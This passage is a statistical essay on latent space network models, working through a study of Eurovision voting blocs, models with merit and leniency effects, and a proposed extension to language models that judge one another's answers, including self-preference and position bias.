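The positions do not depend on the contest k, so all 18 contests share one map, and only two numbers change from year to year. The intercept α(k) sets the highest possible chance of a vote, which is the chance between two countries at the same point. The weight β(k), which cannot be negative, measures how closely that year's votes follow the map. If β(k) is zero, the positions make no difference and every country has the same chance of voting for every other, e^α / (1 + e^α). Statisticians call this a random graph, in which votes differ from pair to pair only by chance.

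D'Angelo and colleagues justify the shared map by noting that the singers and songs change every year, so each contest is a new observation of the same underlying relations. A strong song can bring a country votes from unexpected places in one year, but it has little influence on a map fitted to all 18 years, so repeated rounds help to separate steady affinity from accident.

The drawback is that countries cannot move between contests. *A Review of Dynamic Network Models with Latent Variables* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes alternatives in which each point takes a small random step between rounds. Those models can follow a changing relationship, but they must estimate new positions for every round. As a partial check on their assumption, D'Angelo and colleagues fitted the contests up to 2007 and those from 2008 separately. The northern and eastern European groups appeared in both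 periods. They could not compare the two maps directly because different countries had taken part.

### Finding the positions

Any proposed set of positions, intercepts and weights implies a chance for every possible vote. Multiplying the chances of what actually happened gives the likelihood of that proposal. Its logarithm is a sum over all years and all ordered pairs:

Σ h_ij(k) × [y_ij(k) η_ij(k) − ln(1 + e^η_ij(k))], with η_ij(k) = α(k) − β(k) d_ij

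y_ij(k) is 1 if country i voted for country j in year k, and 0 if it did not. h_ij(k) is 1 if i could have voted for j that year; otherwise it is 0, and the pair drops out of the sum. The model needs this term because the line-up kept changing, and after 2004 an average of 14 of the 49 countries were absent each year. Others lost in a semi-final but could still vote in the final. The model includes the votes these countries cast but leaves out the votes they could not have received, so it doesn't treat their absence from the final as a rejection by other countries.

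D'Angelo and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which combines the likelihood with a prior that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the votes. The prior for each position is a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, so most points should lie near the centre. They chose two dimensions so they could draw the result and compare it with an ordinary map. The intercepts and weights have normal priors cut off at a lower limit. This limit is zero for the weights, and for the intercepts it keeps the maximum chance of a vote above about 8%. They estimated the averages and spreads of these priors from the data.

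No formula gives the most plausible values, so a computer searches for them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a rough map, based on how many steps along the ties separate each pair of countries in one contest. Then it repeats the following cycle:

1. It draws new values for the averages and spreads of the priors.
2. For each year except the reference year, it proposes a new intercept and weight together, because the two tend to be correlated.
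3. It proposes a new position for each country, one country at a time.

The computer accepts each proposal in steps 2 and 3 with a probability that depends on how well the new values agree with the votes and the priors. It sometimes accepts worse values, which lets the search leave a poor region. D'Angelo and colleagues ran 50,000 cycles and discarded the first 5,000. The average of the remaining values is the estimate, and their spread shows its uncertainty.

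Only distances enter the likelihood, so rotating, flipping or shifting the whole map doesn't change the probability of any vote. But if the map turned during sampling, averaging a country's coordinates would blur them. Hoff and colleagues prevent this by rotating, flipping and shifting each sampled map until it lies as close as possible to a fixed reference map, a step known as a Procrustes transformation. D'Angelo and colleagues instead compare each new map with the previous one and discard the new one if their correlation is above 0.85. The usual algorithm has no such rule, so it is important that they also tested their method on artificial data.

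Turning the map does not remove every ambiguity. In a map of marriages between 15 Florentine families, Hoff and colleagues found two arrangements that fitted equally well but put some families on opposite sides of another family. When a search visits both arrangements, as theirs did, a family's average position can fall between the two, where neither arrangement puts it.

The scale of the map is arbitrary too, because doubling every d and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore fix β at 1 for 1998 and express the other weights relative to that year. They also fix α at 0 for 1998, because adding the same constant to α and to every d would leave that year's probabilities unchanged.

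This second argument is weaker than the first. It would hold if the distances could take any values, but 49 points cannot stay on a flat map if all their squared distances increase by the same amount. Because the map already rules out that change, fixing α adds an assumption about 1998.

### How much the map explains

D'Angelo and colleagues compared six versions of the model. Some included facts about each pair of countries: the logarithm of the geographic distance between them, and whether they shared a border, an official language, a widely spoken language or a common history. They used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for complexity, so a lower score is better.

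| What the model includes | DIC |
|---|---|
| Positions and shared borders | 19,412 |
| Positions and geographic distance | 19,462 |
| Positions and all five facts | 19,495 |
| Positions only | 19,584 |
| Shared borders only | 23,341 |
| Neither (a random graph) | 23,900 |

Adding positions to the model with borders lowers the DIC by 3,929, while adding borders to the model with positions lowers it by only 172. The positions therefore capture much that shared borders do not. None of the six versions has sender or receiver effects, which would represent leniency and merit, so part of what the positions explain could be the lasting popularity of some countries.

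The border effect is 0.60 on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10. D'Angelo and colleagues coded a shared border as 0 and its absence as 1, so the effect is a penalty on countries that are not neighbours. At the same distance on the latent map, neighbours have about 1.8 times the odds of voting for each other that non-neighbours have. In the version with all five facts, the other four have effects close to zero.

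The latent map only partly resembles the map of Europe. It has denser areas that look like northern, eastern and north-eastern Europe, but Spain lies closer to Romania than to Portugal or France. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that Romanians are one of the largest immigrant groups in Spain, and suggest that migration may explain some of the differences from geography, but the model does not test this.

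They also measured the match by listing each country's nearest neighbours on both maps. Of the five nearest on the latent map, an average of 21% were also among the five nearest geographically, compared with about 10% expected by chance. For the ten nearest, the overlap was 37%, compared with about 21% by chance. The overlap is roughly twice what chance would give, but geography still doesn't explain most of the pattern. Sharing a border was a weaker guide, as bordering countries made up only 11% of the nearest neighbours on the latent map, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

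According to the study, the published positions come from the version with all five facts, while the yearly estimates below come from the version with borders alone. The difference should matter little, because the map made with all five facts and the map made with none had a correlation of 0.975.

### Years when the map mattered more

| Year | α | β (standard deviation) | Year | α | β (standard deviation) |
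|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) | 2007 | 1.15 | 0.92 (0.14) |
| 1999 | 0.72 | 0.36 (0.14) | 2008 | 1.01 | 0.92 (0.15) |
| 2000 | 0.89 | 0.67 (0.15) | 2009 | 0.66 | 0.49 (0.14) |
| 2001 | 0.58 | 0.22 (0.12) | 2010 | 0.69 | 0.54 (0.12) |
| 2002 | 0.77 | 0.47 (0.15) | 2011 | 0.84 | 0.70 (0.15) |
| 2003 | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.16) | 2012 | 0.79 | 0.75 (0.14) |
| 2004 | 0.82 | 0.59 (0.16) | 2013 | 0.76 | 0.73 (0.13) |
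| 2005 | 0.86 | 0.65 (0.13) | 2014 | 0.57 | 0.48 (0.13) |
| 2006 | 0.76 | 0.50 (0.16) | 2015 | 0.91 | 1.01 (0.17) |

The estimated weight is lowest for 2001 and highest for 2015. For example, suppose two countries share a border, so the border penalty is zero, and their squared distance is 2. The log-odds of a vote in 2015 are 0.91 − 1.01 × 2 = −1.11, a chance of about 25%. In 2001 they are 0.58 − 0.22 × 2 = 0.14, a chance of about 53%.

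| Squared distance | Chance of a vote in 2001 | Chance of a vote in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Close neighbours had nearly the same chance of a vote in 2001 and 2015. A vote between distant countries was quite likely in 2001 but very unlikely in 2015. Without a shared border, the 25% chance in 2015 would fall to about 15%.

D'Angelo's doctoral thesis, *Latent space models for multidimensional network data*, contains a later version of the study. In it, D'Angelo takes the absence of zero estimates for the weights as a sign that the map always played some role. That is weak evidence for the years with low weights. The model does not allow negative weights, so the average of the sampled weights will be above zero even if the true weight is exactly zero. The estimate for 2001 is less than two standard deviations above zero, so the votes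 that year may have depended very little on the map. In most other years, the estimate is at least three standard deviations above zero.

The weight for 1998 should not be read as a finding, and the fixed intercept for that year seems too low. D'Angelo and colleagues derived the intercept from the share of possible votes that countries cast, which they put at about 11%. The formula given for their software in R-universe's *Package 'spaceNet'* divides the votes by all ordered pairs of countries in the data, including countries absent that year. Eleven per cent of 2,352 pairs is roughly the number of votes that 25 countries would cast. Each of those 25 had only 24 others to choose from, so the share among countries that were present was about 42%. But with α at 0, the chance of a vote can never exceed 50% for neighbours or 35% for other pairs, so the model must predict too few votes in 1998,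 wherever it places the countries.

This probably has little effect on the other results. D'Angelo repeated the analysis with other reference years and found no substantial change in the pattern of weights, and the new maps were highly correlated with the original. Comparisons among the other 17 years therefore look reliable, but not the thesis's claim that the map mattered about as much in 2015 as in 1998.

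D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim of bias in Eurovision voting, and that geography alone cannot explain it. The claim of bias goes further than the model, which shows only affinity. Two countries may be close on the map because their voters favour each other's country whatever the song, or because they enjoy the same kind of music and keep entering it. Most people would call only the first of these bias, but both would produce steady votes between the countries while the songs change every year.

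### Testing the method on artificial votes

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether the method could recover a known map by generating ties from positions they had chosen and then estimating the positions from those ties. In the tests closest to the Eurovision data, with 50 participants and 10, 20 or 30 rounds, the correlation between the true and recovered maps was 0.96 or 0.97. Removing some participants from some rounds, at about the rate seen in Eurovision, made almost no difference.

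Results were less consistent with fewer rounds. D'Angelo and colleagues also tested positions drawn from two distributions that did not match the prior, one with separate clusters and one with a few participants far from everyone else. The lowest correlation was 0.80, for 100 participants and three rounds with some of these outliers. Estimates of the yearly parameters could also be inaccurate. In one test with 100 participants and three rounds, the true weights were 0.70 and 1.09, but the average estimates were 0.90 and 1.32. Both were too high by a similar proportion, so their order was still correct.

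D'Angelo and colleagues compared their model, which uses one set of positions for all rounds, with an older model by Gollini and Murphy (2016), which gives each round its own positions scattered around a common map. Their model did better in all three tests on artificial data, with correlations of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.95 against 0.46, 0.79 and 0.57. But the data were generated from a single set of positions, which favours their model. The older model was also fitted with a faster, approximate method, and D'Angelo's thesis reports that it can give better estimates when fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

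In all these tests, the artificial votes followed the same equation that the method then fitted. No participant was better than another except by being closer to more of the others. The tests therefore don't show what happens to the map when some countries send better songs year after year.

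## Adding merit to the map

The model that D'Angelo, Murphy and Alfò fitted to the Eurovision votes has no term for song quality. If one country enters better songs than the others for eighteen years, the extra votes it receives can only affect its position on the map.

### Why popular countries move to the centre

Suppose n countries have positions z_1 to z_n, and call the average of these positions the centre, z̄. For any country j,

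average of |z_i − z_j|² over all i = |z_j − z̄|² + V

where V is the average squared distance of all the countries from the centre, which is the same whichever j we choose. (The average includes country j itself, at distance zero. Leaving j out multiplies the result by n/(n − 1) and does not change the order of the countries.) A country can therefore be close to the others on average only by being close to the centre. With the weight that D'Angelo and colleagues estimated for 2015, a country 1.5 units from the centre has average log-odds of a vote about 2.3 lower than a country at the centre.

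In a model with only distances, general popularity looks like affinity with everyone. A country whose songs everyone dislikes moves to the edge, as if it were culturally remote. Distance is also the same in both directions. A country that moves to the centre because it receives many votes therefore becomes more likely, in the model, to vote for everyone else, even though each country casts exactly ten votes. A country with both good songs and loyal neighbours ends up between the centre and its neighbours, so its position accurately reflects neither its songs' quality nor its neighbours' loyalty.

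D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the map does not always place the most successful countries in the middle. Sweden won three of the eighteen contests and Denmark two, more than any other country, but Denmark lies near a group of northern European countries. This shows that the map is more than a ranking of the contestants. Denmark's position doesn't rule out an effect of merit on the map, though, because two wins in eighteen years are weak evidence of lasting popularity, and the model counts how often a country reached other countries' top tens, in good years and bad. A better check would compare each country's distance from the centre with its share of all the votes it could have received.

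### Sender and receiver effects

The obvious repair is to give popularity a term of its own. Krivitsky and colleagues did this for a single network in 2009. In the notation used here, the formula that *COVID-19 and social media* gives for their model is

logit p_ij = α − |z_i − z_j| + a_i + b_j

The sender effect a_i, which corresponds to leniency, raises or lowers every vote that i casts. The receiver effect b_j, which corresponds to merit, raises or lowers every vote that j receives. A popular country can now have a high b_j and stay near its real allies on the map.

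D'Angelo, Alfò and Murphy (2019), in *Modelling heterogeneity in Latent Space Models for Multidimensional Networks*, extended their own model for repeated rounds in a similar way. Each of the two effects can be absent, constant across rounds, or free to vary from round to round, which makes nine possible models. For Eurovision the natural choice has no sender effect, because every country casts ten votes, and a receiver effect that varies by year, because every country enters a new song. The model is then

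logit p_ij(k) = α(k) b_j(k) − β(k) d_ij

where d_ij is again the squared distance and b_j(k) lies between −1 and 1. The effect multiplies the intercept instead of adding to it, so α(k) still sets the highest possible chance of a vote in year k. If α(k) is 1.5, a country at the same point as the judge has an 82% chance of a vote with the best possible song and an 18% chance with the worst. The intercept cannot be negative, since a negative α(k) would turn a better song into a lower chance.

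A limitation of this design is that α(k) sets both the highest chance of a vote and the largest possible gap between good and bad songs, so a year with very unequal songs must also have a high maximum chance of a vote. D'Angelo and colleagues must also fix one receiver effect in each round. They set it to 1 for the participant that received the most ties, so all the other effects are relative to that participant. *Latent space models for networks with nodal multiplicative effects* (2026) describes a related problem in another model with multiplicative effects, where changes in the scale of the positions can be offset by changes in the effects unless a constraint prevents it.

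To test whether the method can recover merit and the map together, D'Angelo and colleagues generated ten artificial networks of 50 participants for each of five versions of the model, then fitted the correct version to each network. In the version suited to Eurovision, the true and estimated positions had a correlation of 0.92 with five rounds and 0.93 with ten. The rank correlation between true and estimated receiver effects averaged between 0.61 and 0.92, depending on the round. When sender and receiver effects both varied by round, the rank correlation for receiver effects fell as low as 0.48, although the positions remained accurate. The map therefore seems easier to recover than the quality of a single year's entry, since every round adds information about the map but only one adds information about that entry.

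They applied the models to trade in ten kinds of fresh fruit among 64 countries in 2013, treating each fruit as a round and each export link as a tie. A quick screening procedure, based on how strongly each country's numbers of links correlate across rounds, favoured a constant sender effect and no receiver effect. The sender effect here measures an exporting country's general success in finding buyers. Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had three of the four largest sender effects, as their many export links would suggest. New Zealand ranked third with only a moderate number of links, because the map placed it far from its customers and its sender effect had to be large to offset the distance.

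### Two meanings of merit

New Zealand could rank third or somewhere in the middle, depending on whether we ask how well it would do with a buyer at no distance or how well it does with the buyers that exist. The same choice arises whenever a model combines a map with sender and receiver effects. To see why, expand the squared distance:

−|z_i − z_j|² = −|z_i|² − |z_j|² + 2 z_i'z_j

The first term depends only on the judge and the second only on the candidate. The last contains the inner product z_i'z_j, which multiplies the two points coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If the model already has a free effect for each judge and each candidate, those effects can absorb the first two terms, leaving only the inner product to describe the pair. The squared-distance model and the inner-product model are then equivalent and make identical predictions. *Exploration of Large Networks with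 Covariates* (Ma and Ma, 2017) shows this for networks without direction. The candidate's effect still differs between the two, since it is b_j in the squared-distance model and b_j − |z_j|² in the inner-product model.

In an example with three judges, Ash and Birch are at position 0 on a line and Cedar is at 3. Each judge marks every set of answers out of twenty. The mark is the candidate's appeal at zero distance minus the squared distance between judge and candidate. That appeal is 16 for Ash, 17 for Birch and 18 for Cedar.

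| Judge | Ash's answers | Birch's answers | Cedar's answers | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 16 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Birch | 16 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Cedar | 7 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Average received | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Cedar has the highest appeal at zero distance but the lowest average appeal to the panel. Double-centring uses the column averages, so it would give Cedar the lowest merit. It would also make Cedar look like a strict judge, although all three judges follow the same rule and Cedar gives low marks only because the others are far away.

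Suppose Elm joins the panel as a fourth judge, at Cedar's position, and gives Ash 7, Birch 8 and Cedar 18. Their averages become 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5, so Cedar moves from last to first even though its answers haven't changed. Average appeal depends on who is on the panel, so it is a useful measure of merit only if the panel resembles the people or models whose opinion matters.

Appeal at zero distance doesn't depend on the panel in this way, but there may be little evidence for it. In the three-judge panel, the only judge at Cedar's position is Cedar. If judges may not mark themselves, as in Eurovision, nobody observes the 18. The model infers it by adding 9 points for distance to the 9 that Cedar receives, and a different rule for how support falls with distance would give a different total. If judges do mark themselves, the 18 includes any special preference Cedar has for its own work.

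The inner-product form makes the choice explicit. Its candidate effect, b_j − |z_j|², is the mark that a judge at the origin of the map would give, apart from that judge's leniency. The three candidates have effects of 16, 17 and 9 with the origin at Ash's position, and 7, 8 and 18 with it at Cedar's. With the origin at the centre of the panel, the effects are 15, 16 and 14, which puts the candidates in the same order as their averages. Moving the origin changes the additive effects but none of the predictions, so data cannot determine where it belongs. Tian, Sun and He (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, set out this ambiguity for undirected networks. Like Ma and Ma, they follow the usual convention of putting the origin at the average position.

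Tian and colleagues also prove that, with enough participants and apart from exceptional cases, the map is ambiguous only in that it can be moved, turned or flipped. For a two-dimensional map without self-ratings, their proof requires more than eight participants. It therefore does not cover a panel of eight language models, but it does not show that eight is too few.

### Affinity that runs one way

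Even with merit added, a map still requires Ash's affinity for Birch to equal Birch's affinity for Ash. Eurovision voting has clear exceptions. In *Measuring Cultural Dynamics Through the Eurovision Song Contest*, García and Tanase (2013) compared the points one country gives another with the average that the other voters give it, both divided by 12. This is a column contrast, and the fixed total of points each country gives removes leniency. By this measure, Turkey consistently supported Armenia more than other countries did, while Armenia usually supported Turkey less than others did. García and Tanase suggest that Armenians living in Turkey account for the first result and historical conflict for the second.

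Additive and multiplicative effects models, which Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, reviews, allow such a difference. For a rating from judge i to candidate j, the basic version is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + u_i'v_j + ε_ij

Each participant has two sets of coordinates. Roughly, u_i describes what i likes as a judge, and v_i describes what i offers as a candidate. Suppose each set has one coordinate, and Ash has u = 2 and v = −1, while Birch has u = 1 and v = 1. Ash's affinity for Birch is 2 × 1 = 2, Birch's affinity for Ash is 1 × (−1) = −1, and Ash's affinity for itself is 2 × (−1) = −2. A distance model can't produce that last result, because every participant is at distance zero from itself and so has the highest possible affinity for its own work. On a panel that includes self-ratings, a distance model therefore builds in self-preference regardless of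 the marks.

In Hoff's model, the coordinates in u average zero across participants, so the product adds little or nothing to a candidate's average rating. The receiver effect b_j therefore measures merit in the sense of average appeal to the panel.

Without the product term, this is the psychologists' social relations model. Two correlations distinguish it from the simple subtraction used on the invented tables. One links a_i and b_i, since the same participant gives and receives ratings, and generous judges may also be good candidates. The other, ρ, links the leftovers ε_ij and ε_ji within a pair, and investigators looking for deals between judges would start there. Both make mutual ratings resemble each other:

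covariance of y_ij and y_ji = 2σ_ab + ρσ²

Here σ_ab is the covariance between a participant's sender and receiver effects, and σ² is the variance of the residuals. Two judges may rate each other highly because both rate generously and perform well, even if they have no particular affinity for each other. When σ_ab is positive, the raw similarity of mutual ratings therefore overstates how much is specific to the pair.

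These correlations also affect how much evidence a table contains. Hoff analysed exports among 30 countries in 1990 and asked whether countries whose citizens have more access to government trade more. An ordinary regression treated the 870 flows as independent and put the effect for importers at 0.022, about six times its standard error. The social relations version gave the same estimate, but its standard error was four times as large, so the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The flows were not independent because they came from only 30 countries. Likewise, thousands of marks from eight judges contain less evidence than the same number of independent marks would.

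However, the social relations model cannot produce groups. When Hoff simulated trade from the fitted model, every simulation had less clustering among triples of countries than the real data. Once the model included two-dimensional product terms, the simulated clustering centred on the observed value, and the estimated coordinates formed one cluster of Pacific countries and another of mostly European ones.

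A distance map can represent groups too, but unlike the product model, it forces participants who resemble each other to have strong ties. Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2016) explain in *Inferential Approaches for Network Analysis* that two participants at the same point on a map must have the same relations with everyone else and a strong tie to each other. Yet two real judges may share the same tastes and the same admirers and still rate each other poorly. Hoff reports a 2008 result that a product model needs at most one extra dimension to put all the pairs in the same order as a distance model does. But some one-dimensional product models produce orderings that no distance model can match in any number of dimensions. The product model is more flexible but harder to read, because each participant has two points and the reader must compare angles instead of distances.

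### What repeated contests add

Repeated contests separate what persists between two countries from what changes with each year's songs. Write the rating in year k as

y_ij(k) = μ(k) + a_i(k) + b_j(k) + γ_ij + ε_ij(k)

The receiver effect b_j(k) captures the judges' collective opinion of country j's song in year k. The affinity γ_ij has no k because it stays the same from year to year. If every country takes part every year, double-centring each year's table removes the first three terms. Averaging what remains over eighteen contests gives γ_ij plus an error about a quarter as large as the error from a single contest.

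Letting the receiver effect vary by year also gives more reliable estimates of how much distance on the map mattered each year. In a year with a few outstanding songs, votes for them come from all over the map. A model without a receiver effect can account for this only by reducing that year's weight on distance. The low weight that D'Angelo and colleagues found for 2001 may therefore mean that countries set their affinities aside, or only that they agreed about the best songs.

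This reasoning assumes that the quality of a country's songs is independent from year to year, but some countries may send better songs every year, perhaps because they have a larger music industry. In a model with distances alone, that lasting advantage distorts the map. Adding a receiver effect keeps it from distorting the affinities, and the advantage appears as a high average b_j(k) instead. We cannot tell from the receiver effect whether the country has good songwriters or is simply well liked across Europe, since both bring extra votes from everyone.

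The model also requires affinities to stay constant over time. Suppose one country favours another by two points a year for nine years, then not at all for the next nine. The average over the eighteen years is one point, which is wrong in every year, and the model treats each year's difference from that average as noise.

Musical style is the hardest case, because if a country always enters the same style, more contests cannot separate liking for the country from liking for the style. Years when the country enters something unusual are more useful. An analyst could code the style of each song, give the song its own coordinates, v_j(k), and check whether the neighbours' support followed the style or stayed with the country.

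### Favouritism in the Eurovision votes

Blangiardo and Baio (2018), in *Evidence of bias in the Eurovision song contest*, used repeated votes between the same countries, without a latent map. They modelled the points, from 0 to 12, that voting countries gave to performing countries in the finals of 1998 to 2012, covering 1,937 voter-performer pairs. Each pair has its own effect, which applies in every year the two countries met. Its expected size depends on whether the countries share a border, how many people from the performer's country live in the voter's, and which of four groups the voter belongs to. The model infers these groups from the votes and also adjusts for the year, the language of the song and the type of act.

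This kind of model is hierarchical, meaning the pair effects come from a common distribution whose features are estimated partly from the votes. It pulls uncertain estimates toward what is typical for similar pairs. This keeps one generous vote between two countries that rarely meet from looking like a lasting friendship, but it also makes unusual pairs harder to detect.

Sharing a border multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 3.4, and migration also had a positive effect. To look for bias, Blangiardo and Baio put all the pair effects on a common scale and called an effect substantial if it lay more than 1.96 standard deviations from the overall average. They found favouritism in some pairs, such as Denmark's votes for Sweden, Cyprus's for Greece and Germany's for Turkey. No pair had a probability above 0.75 of a substantial negative effect. They concluded that the voting showed mild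 favouritism and no systematic discrimination.

Blangiardo and Baio's model has no general term for the performing country, so lasting popularity goes into the pair effects. Many voters had effects clearly above zero for Greece, and none had effects clearly below it. For Albania, many were clearly below. Blangiardo and Baio read the first pattern as a general positive attitude toward Greece, perhaps due to migration, but better Greek songs would produce the same pattern. The missing term can also hide or exaggerate favouritism. Macedonia and Montenegro supported Albania more than most countries did but did not reach the threshold for favouritism. Their support might have stood out if it had been measured against Albania's low average instead of the average for all pairs. A voter could also seem to favour Greece while giving it little more than everyone else did.

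The pair effects roughly followed a normal distribution, in which about one pair in forty lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average, however small the effects are. The pairs above this threshold have the largest affinities, but finding a few of them doesn't show that affinity in general is large.

Discrimination is also harder to detect in these votes than favouritism. Each country can reward only ten songs, so most contestants get nothing from it, and a zero could mean eleventh place or active hostility. Hoff notes the same problem in surveys that ask people to name a limited number of friends. Once the list is full, leaving someone out doesn't show whether they came next or last. Repeated zeros for a song that everyone else rewards are more informative, and García and Tanase found this pattern between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which consistently avoided voting for each other.

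García and Tanase also tested whether song quality alone could produce the votes. They simulated contests in which each voting country ranks the songs by

score = w × quality + (1 − w) × affinity

and then gives its points to the top ten. They drew quality from the real distribution of countries' shares of the points, drew a separate affinity for each ordered pair from a normal distribution, and set w to 0.5. They then compared the resulting column contrasts with those in the real contests of 2004 to 2012.

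The mixture fitted better than random voting in every year, and typically explained an additional 40% of the variance in the distribution of contrasts. The best fit always had affinities with a standard deviation of 0.075. For comparison, if 25 songs shared the points equally, each would have a quality of 0.04. Simulations with no affinity fitted inconsistently from year to year. The best mixture still differed from the real distribution by more than chance would explain, and García and Tanase accept that the model is incomplete.

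The simulation supports the view that both quality and affinity matter, but it does not show how much each contributes. Only the order of the scores affects the votes, so a weight of 0.8 on quality, with affinities four times as spread out, would produce exactly the same contests as equal weights. The measure of quality also depends partly on affinity, because it comes from final scores that already include votes from friendly neighbours. García and Tanase drew every affinity separately, so their simulated contests contain no blocs. The comparison therefore tests how widely countries' votes depart from the consensus, but not which countries favour which.

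## Fitting the model to language models that grade one another

No published study seems to have placed AI judges on a latent distance map using their ratings of one another, so the model in this section is a proposal. Most of its parts exist in work on voting, examinations and the ranking of language models. The main doubt is whether a panel of AI judges produces enough data to estimate all the parts together.

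### One choice, term by term

Suppose judge j reads two answers to prompt k, one by candidate c and one by candidate e, and picks the better one. The proposed model is

logit P(j picks c over e on prompt k) = π_j + (b_ck − b_ek) + (s_jc − s_je) − (d_jc − d_je)

The position effect π_j is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, so it changes sign when c comes second. The merits b_ck and b_ek belong to the two answers and are the same for every judge. The self term s_jc is zero unless candidate c is judge j. The distances d come from the map, and a candidate closer to the judge gets more support.

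For example, Ash compares Birch's answer with Cedar's. Cedar's answer has a merit of 1.4 and Birch's has 1.0, but Birch is at distance 0.3 from Ash and Cedar is at 1.2. Ash's position effect is 0.2 in favor of the first answer. With Birch's answer first, the log-odds that Ash picks it are 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.7, which is a probability of 67%. With Cedar's first, they are −0.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.3, or 57%. Ash prefers the weaker answer in both orders because Birch's closeness outweighs the difference in merit.

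Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) use a similar equation in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, with a free affinity term in place of the distances. They fitted it to MT-Bench, the questions and verdicts from Zheng and colleagues' early study, and estimated GPT-4's affinity for models from its own developer, OpenAI, at 0.411 logits, without a confidence interval. They describe the data as GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 gave all the verdicts, its choices alone cannot support this estimate, because raising the affinity by 0.4 and lowering the merit of every OpenAI model by 0.4 would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The estimate would then depend on the penalty used in the fitting, or on an assumption that GPT-4's scores, unlike its choices, contain no affinity.

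Estimating the position effect also requires a balanced design. In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and Llama-13B the reverse, so an error in the position effect would change their estimated merits. Katoch and colleagues estimated the effect at −0.165, in favour of the second answer. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign may be a misprint, because the estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076. The effect also varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337, so each judge should have its own π_j.

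### What cancels and what doesn't

If judge j scored the answers instead, the expected score for c would be

μ + a_j + b_ck + s_jc − d_jc

and the score for e would have the same form. Subtracting one from the other removes μ and the leniency a_j, so only a model of scores has to estimate leniency.

A judge's sharpness, meaning how reliably it picks the better answer, does not cancel. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference in merit by a number for each judge, g_j. A judge with a g_j near zero picks almost at random, and a higher g_j makes the judge more likely to pick the better answer. If two answers differ by one logit, a judge with g_j = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time and a judge with g_j = 2 picks it 88% of the time. In their simulations, a model that ignored these differences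 between judges gave biased estimates of merit. Its confidence intervals narrowed around those estimates as the number of comparisons grew, so they missed the true merits more often.

Leaving out sharpness could also create false self-preference. Suppose a sharp judge is also the best candidate. It prefers its own answers by more than the other judges do only because it responds more strongly to a difference that they all detect. It would also prefer the second-best candidate to the third by an unusually large margin, so comparisons that don't involve its own work can distinguish sharpness from self-preference. The proposed model should therefore multiply the merit terms by g_j when the panel is large enough to estimate it.

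### Rankings and scores

The Plackett–Luce model is the natural choice for rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of draws from the judge's vase, in which each candidate has some number of tickets. The first name drawn takes first place, the next new name drawn takes second, and so on. *Latent Position Network Models* (2023) traces the combination of this model with a latent map to Gormley and Murphy, who applied it in 2007 to voters' preferences in the 2002 Irish elections.

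In that case the voters and the candidates were different people. Sewell and Chen (2020), in *Analysis of the Formation of the Structure of Social Networks*, adapted the method to a group whose members rank one another. Their data came from 17 students, strangers at first, who ranked the other 16 in fifteen of a semester's sixteen weeks. A student's tickets in another student's vase are

r × e^−d

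where r is the ranked student's general popularity and d is the distance between the two. For two candidates, the log-odds that one ranks above the other are the difference in ln r minus the difference in d. With ln r as merit, these are the merit and distance terms of the pairwise equation, so an analyst can fit rankings and pairwise choices with the same map.

Using full rankings also avoids an arbitrary cut-off. When Sewell and Chen counted only each student's top four choices as ties, and then the top eight, they got two considerably different maps, and neither matched the map from the full rankings. An eight-model panel has complete rankings, so there is no reason to reduce them to a top three.

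Scores from 1 to 10 need an ordinal model, because a judge may treat the step from 7 to 8 as larger than the step from 4 to 5. The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use for panels of human markers, estimates a threshold for each step along with the quality of the work, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the marker. Katoch and colleagues propose it for AI judges. Adding −d_jc and the self term to its log-odds would give the ordinal version of the latent space model.

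Interactions of this general kind occur in AI ratings. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to nine language models' ratings of texts on ten items about hate speech, with an extra term for every combination of language model and item. Thirty of the 90 terms were significant, when four or five would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. But these terms link judges to items, and the map would need to link judges to candidates.

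Analysts should fit leniency and merit together rather than estimate leniency from each judge's average score. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers. Models that their peers scored higher tended to be less generous judges, with a correlation of −0.685. Part of this correlation arises because the measure of generosity leaves out a judge's marks for its own work, so the best model's average is the only one that excludes the best model's answers. If all 12 judges were equally lenient and had no affinities, the correlation would be exactly −1. Their averages would then differ by only about an eleventh as much as their merits, so the observed correlation may still partly reflect a real pattern, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell how much.

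### Prompts are not like yearly contests

A country enters a new song every year, but a language model answers a new prompt with the same weights and much the same habits. The merit of its answer therefore has a lasting part and a part that changes with the prompt:

b_ck = b_c + e_ck

Averaging over thousands of prompts removes e_ck and leaves b_c. In the terms D'Angelo and colleagues use for their models of repeated networks, the receiver effect has a constant part, b_c, and a variable part, e_ck.

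More prompts cannot separate a lasting merit from a lasting affinity, but a second judge can. Let Ash and Elm compare the same two answers, by Birch and Cedar, and subtract Elm's log-odds from Ash's. The merits cancel on every prompt, whether or not they last. Apart from position effects, the result is

(d_Ash,Cedar − d_Ash,Birch) − (d_Elm,Cedar − d_Elm,Birch)

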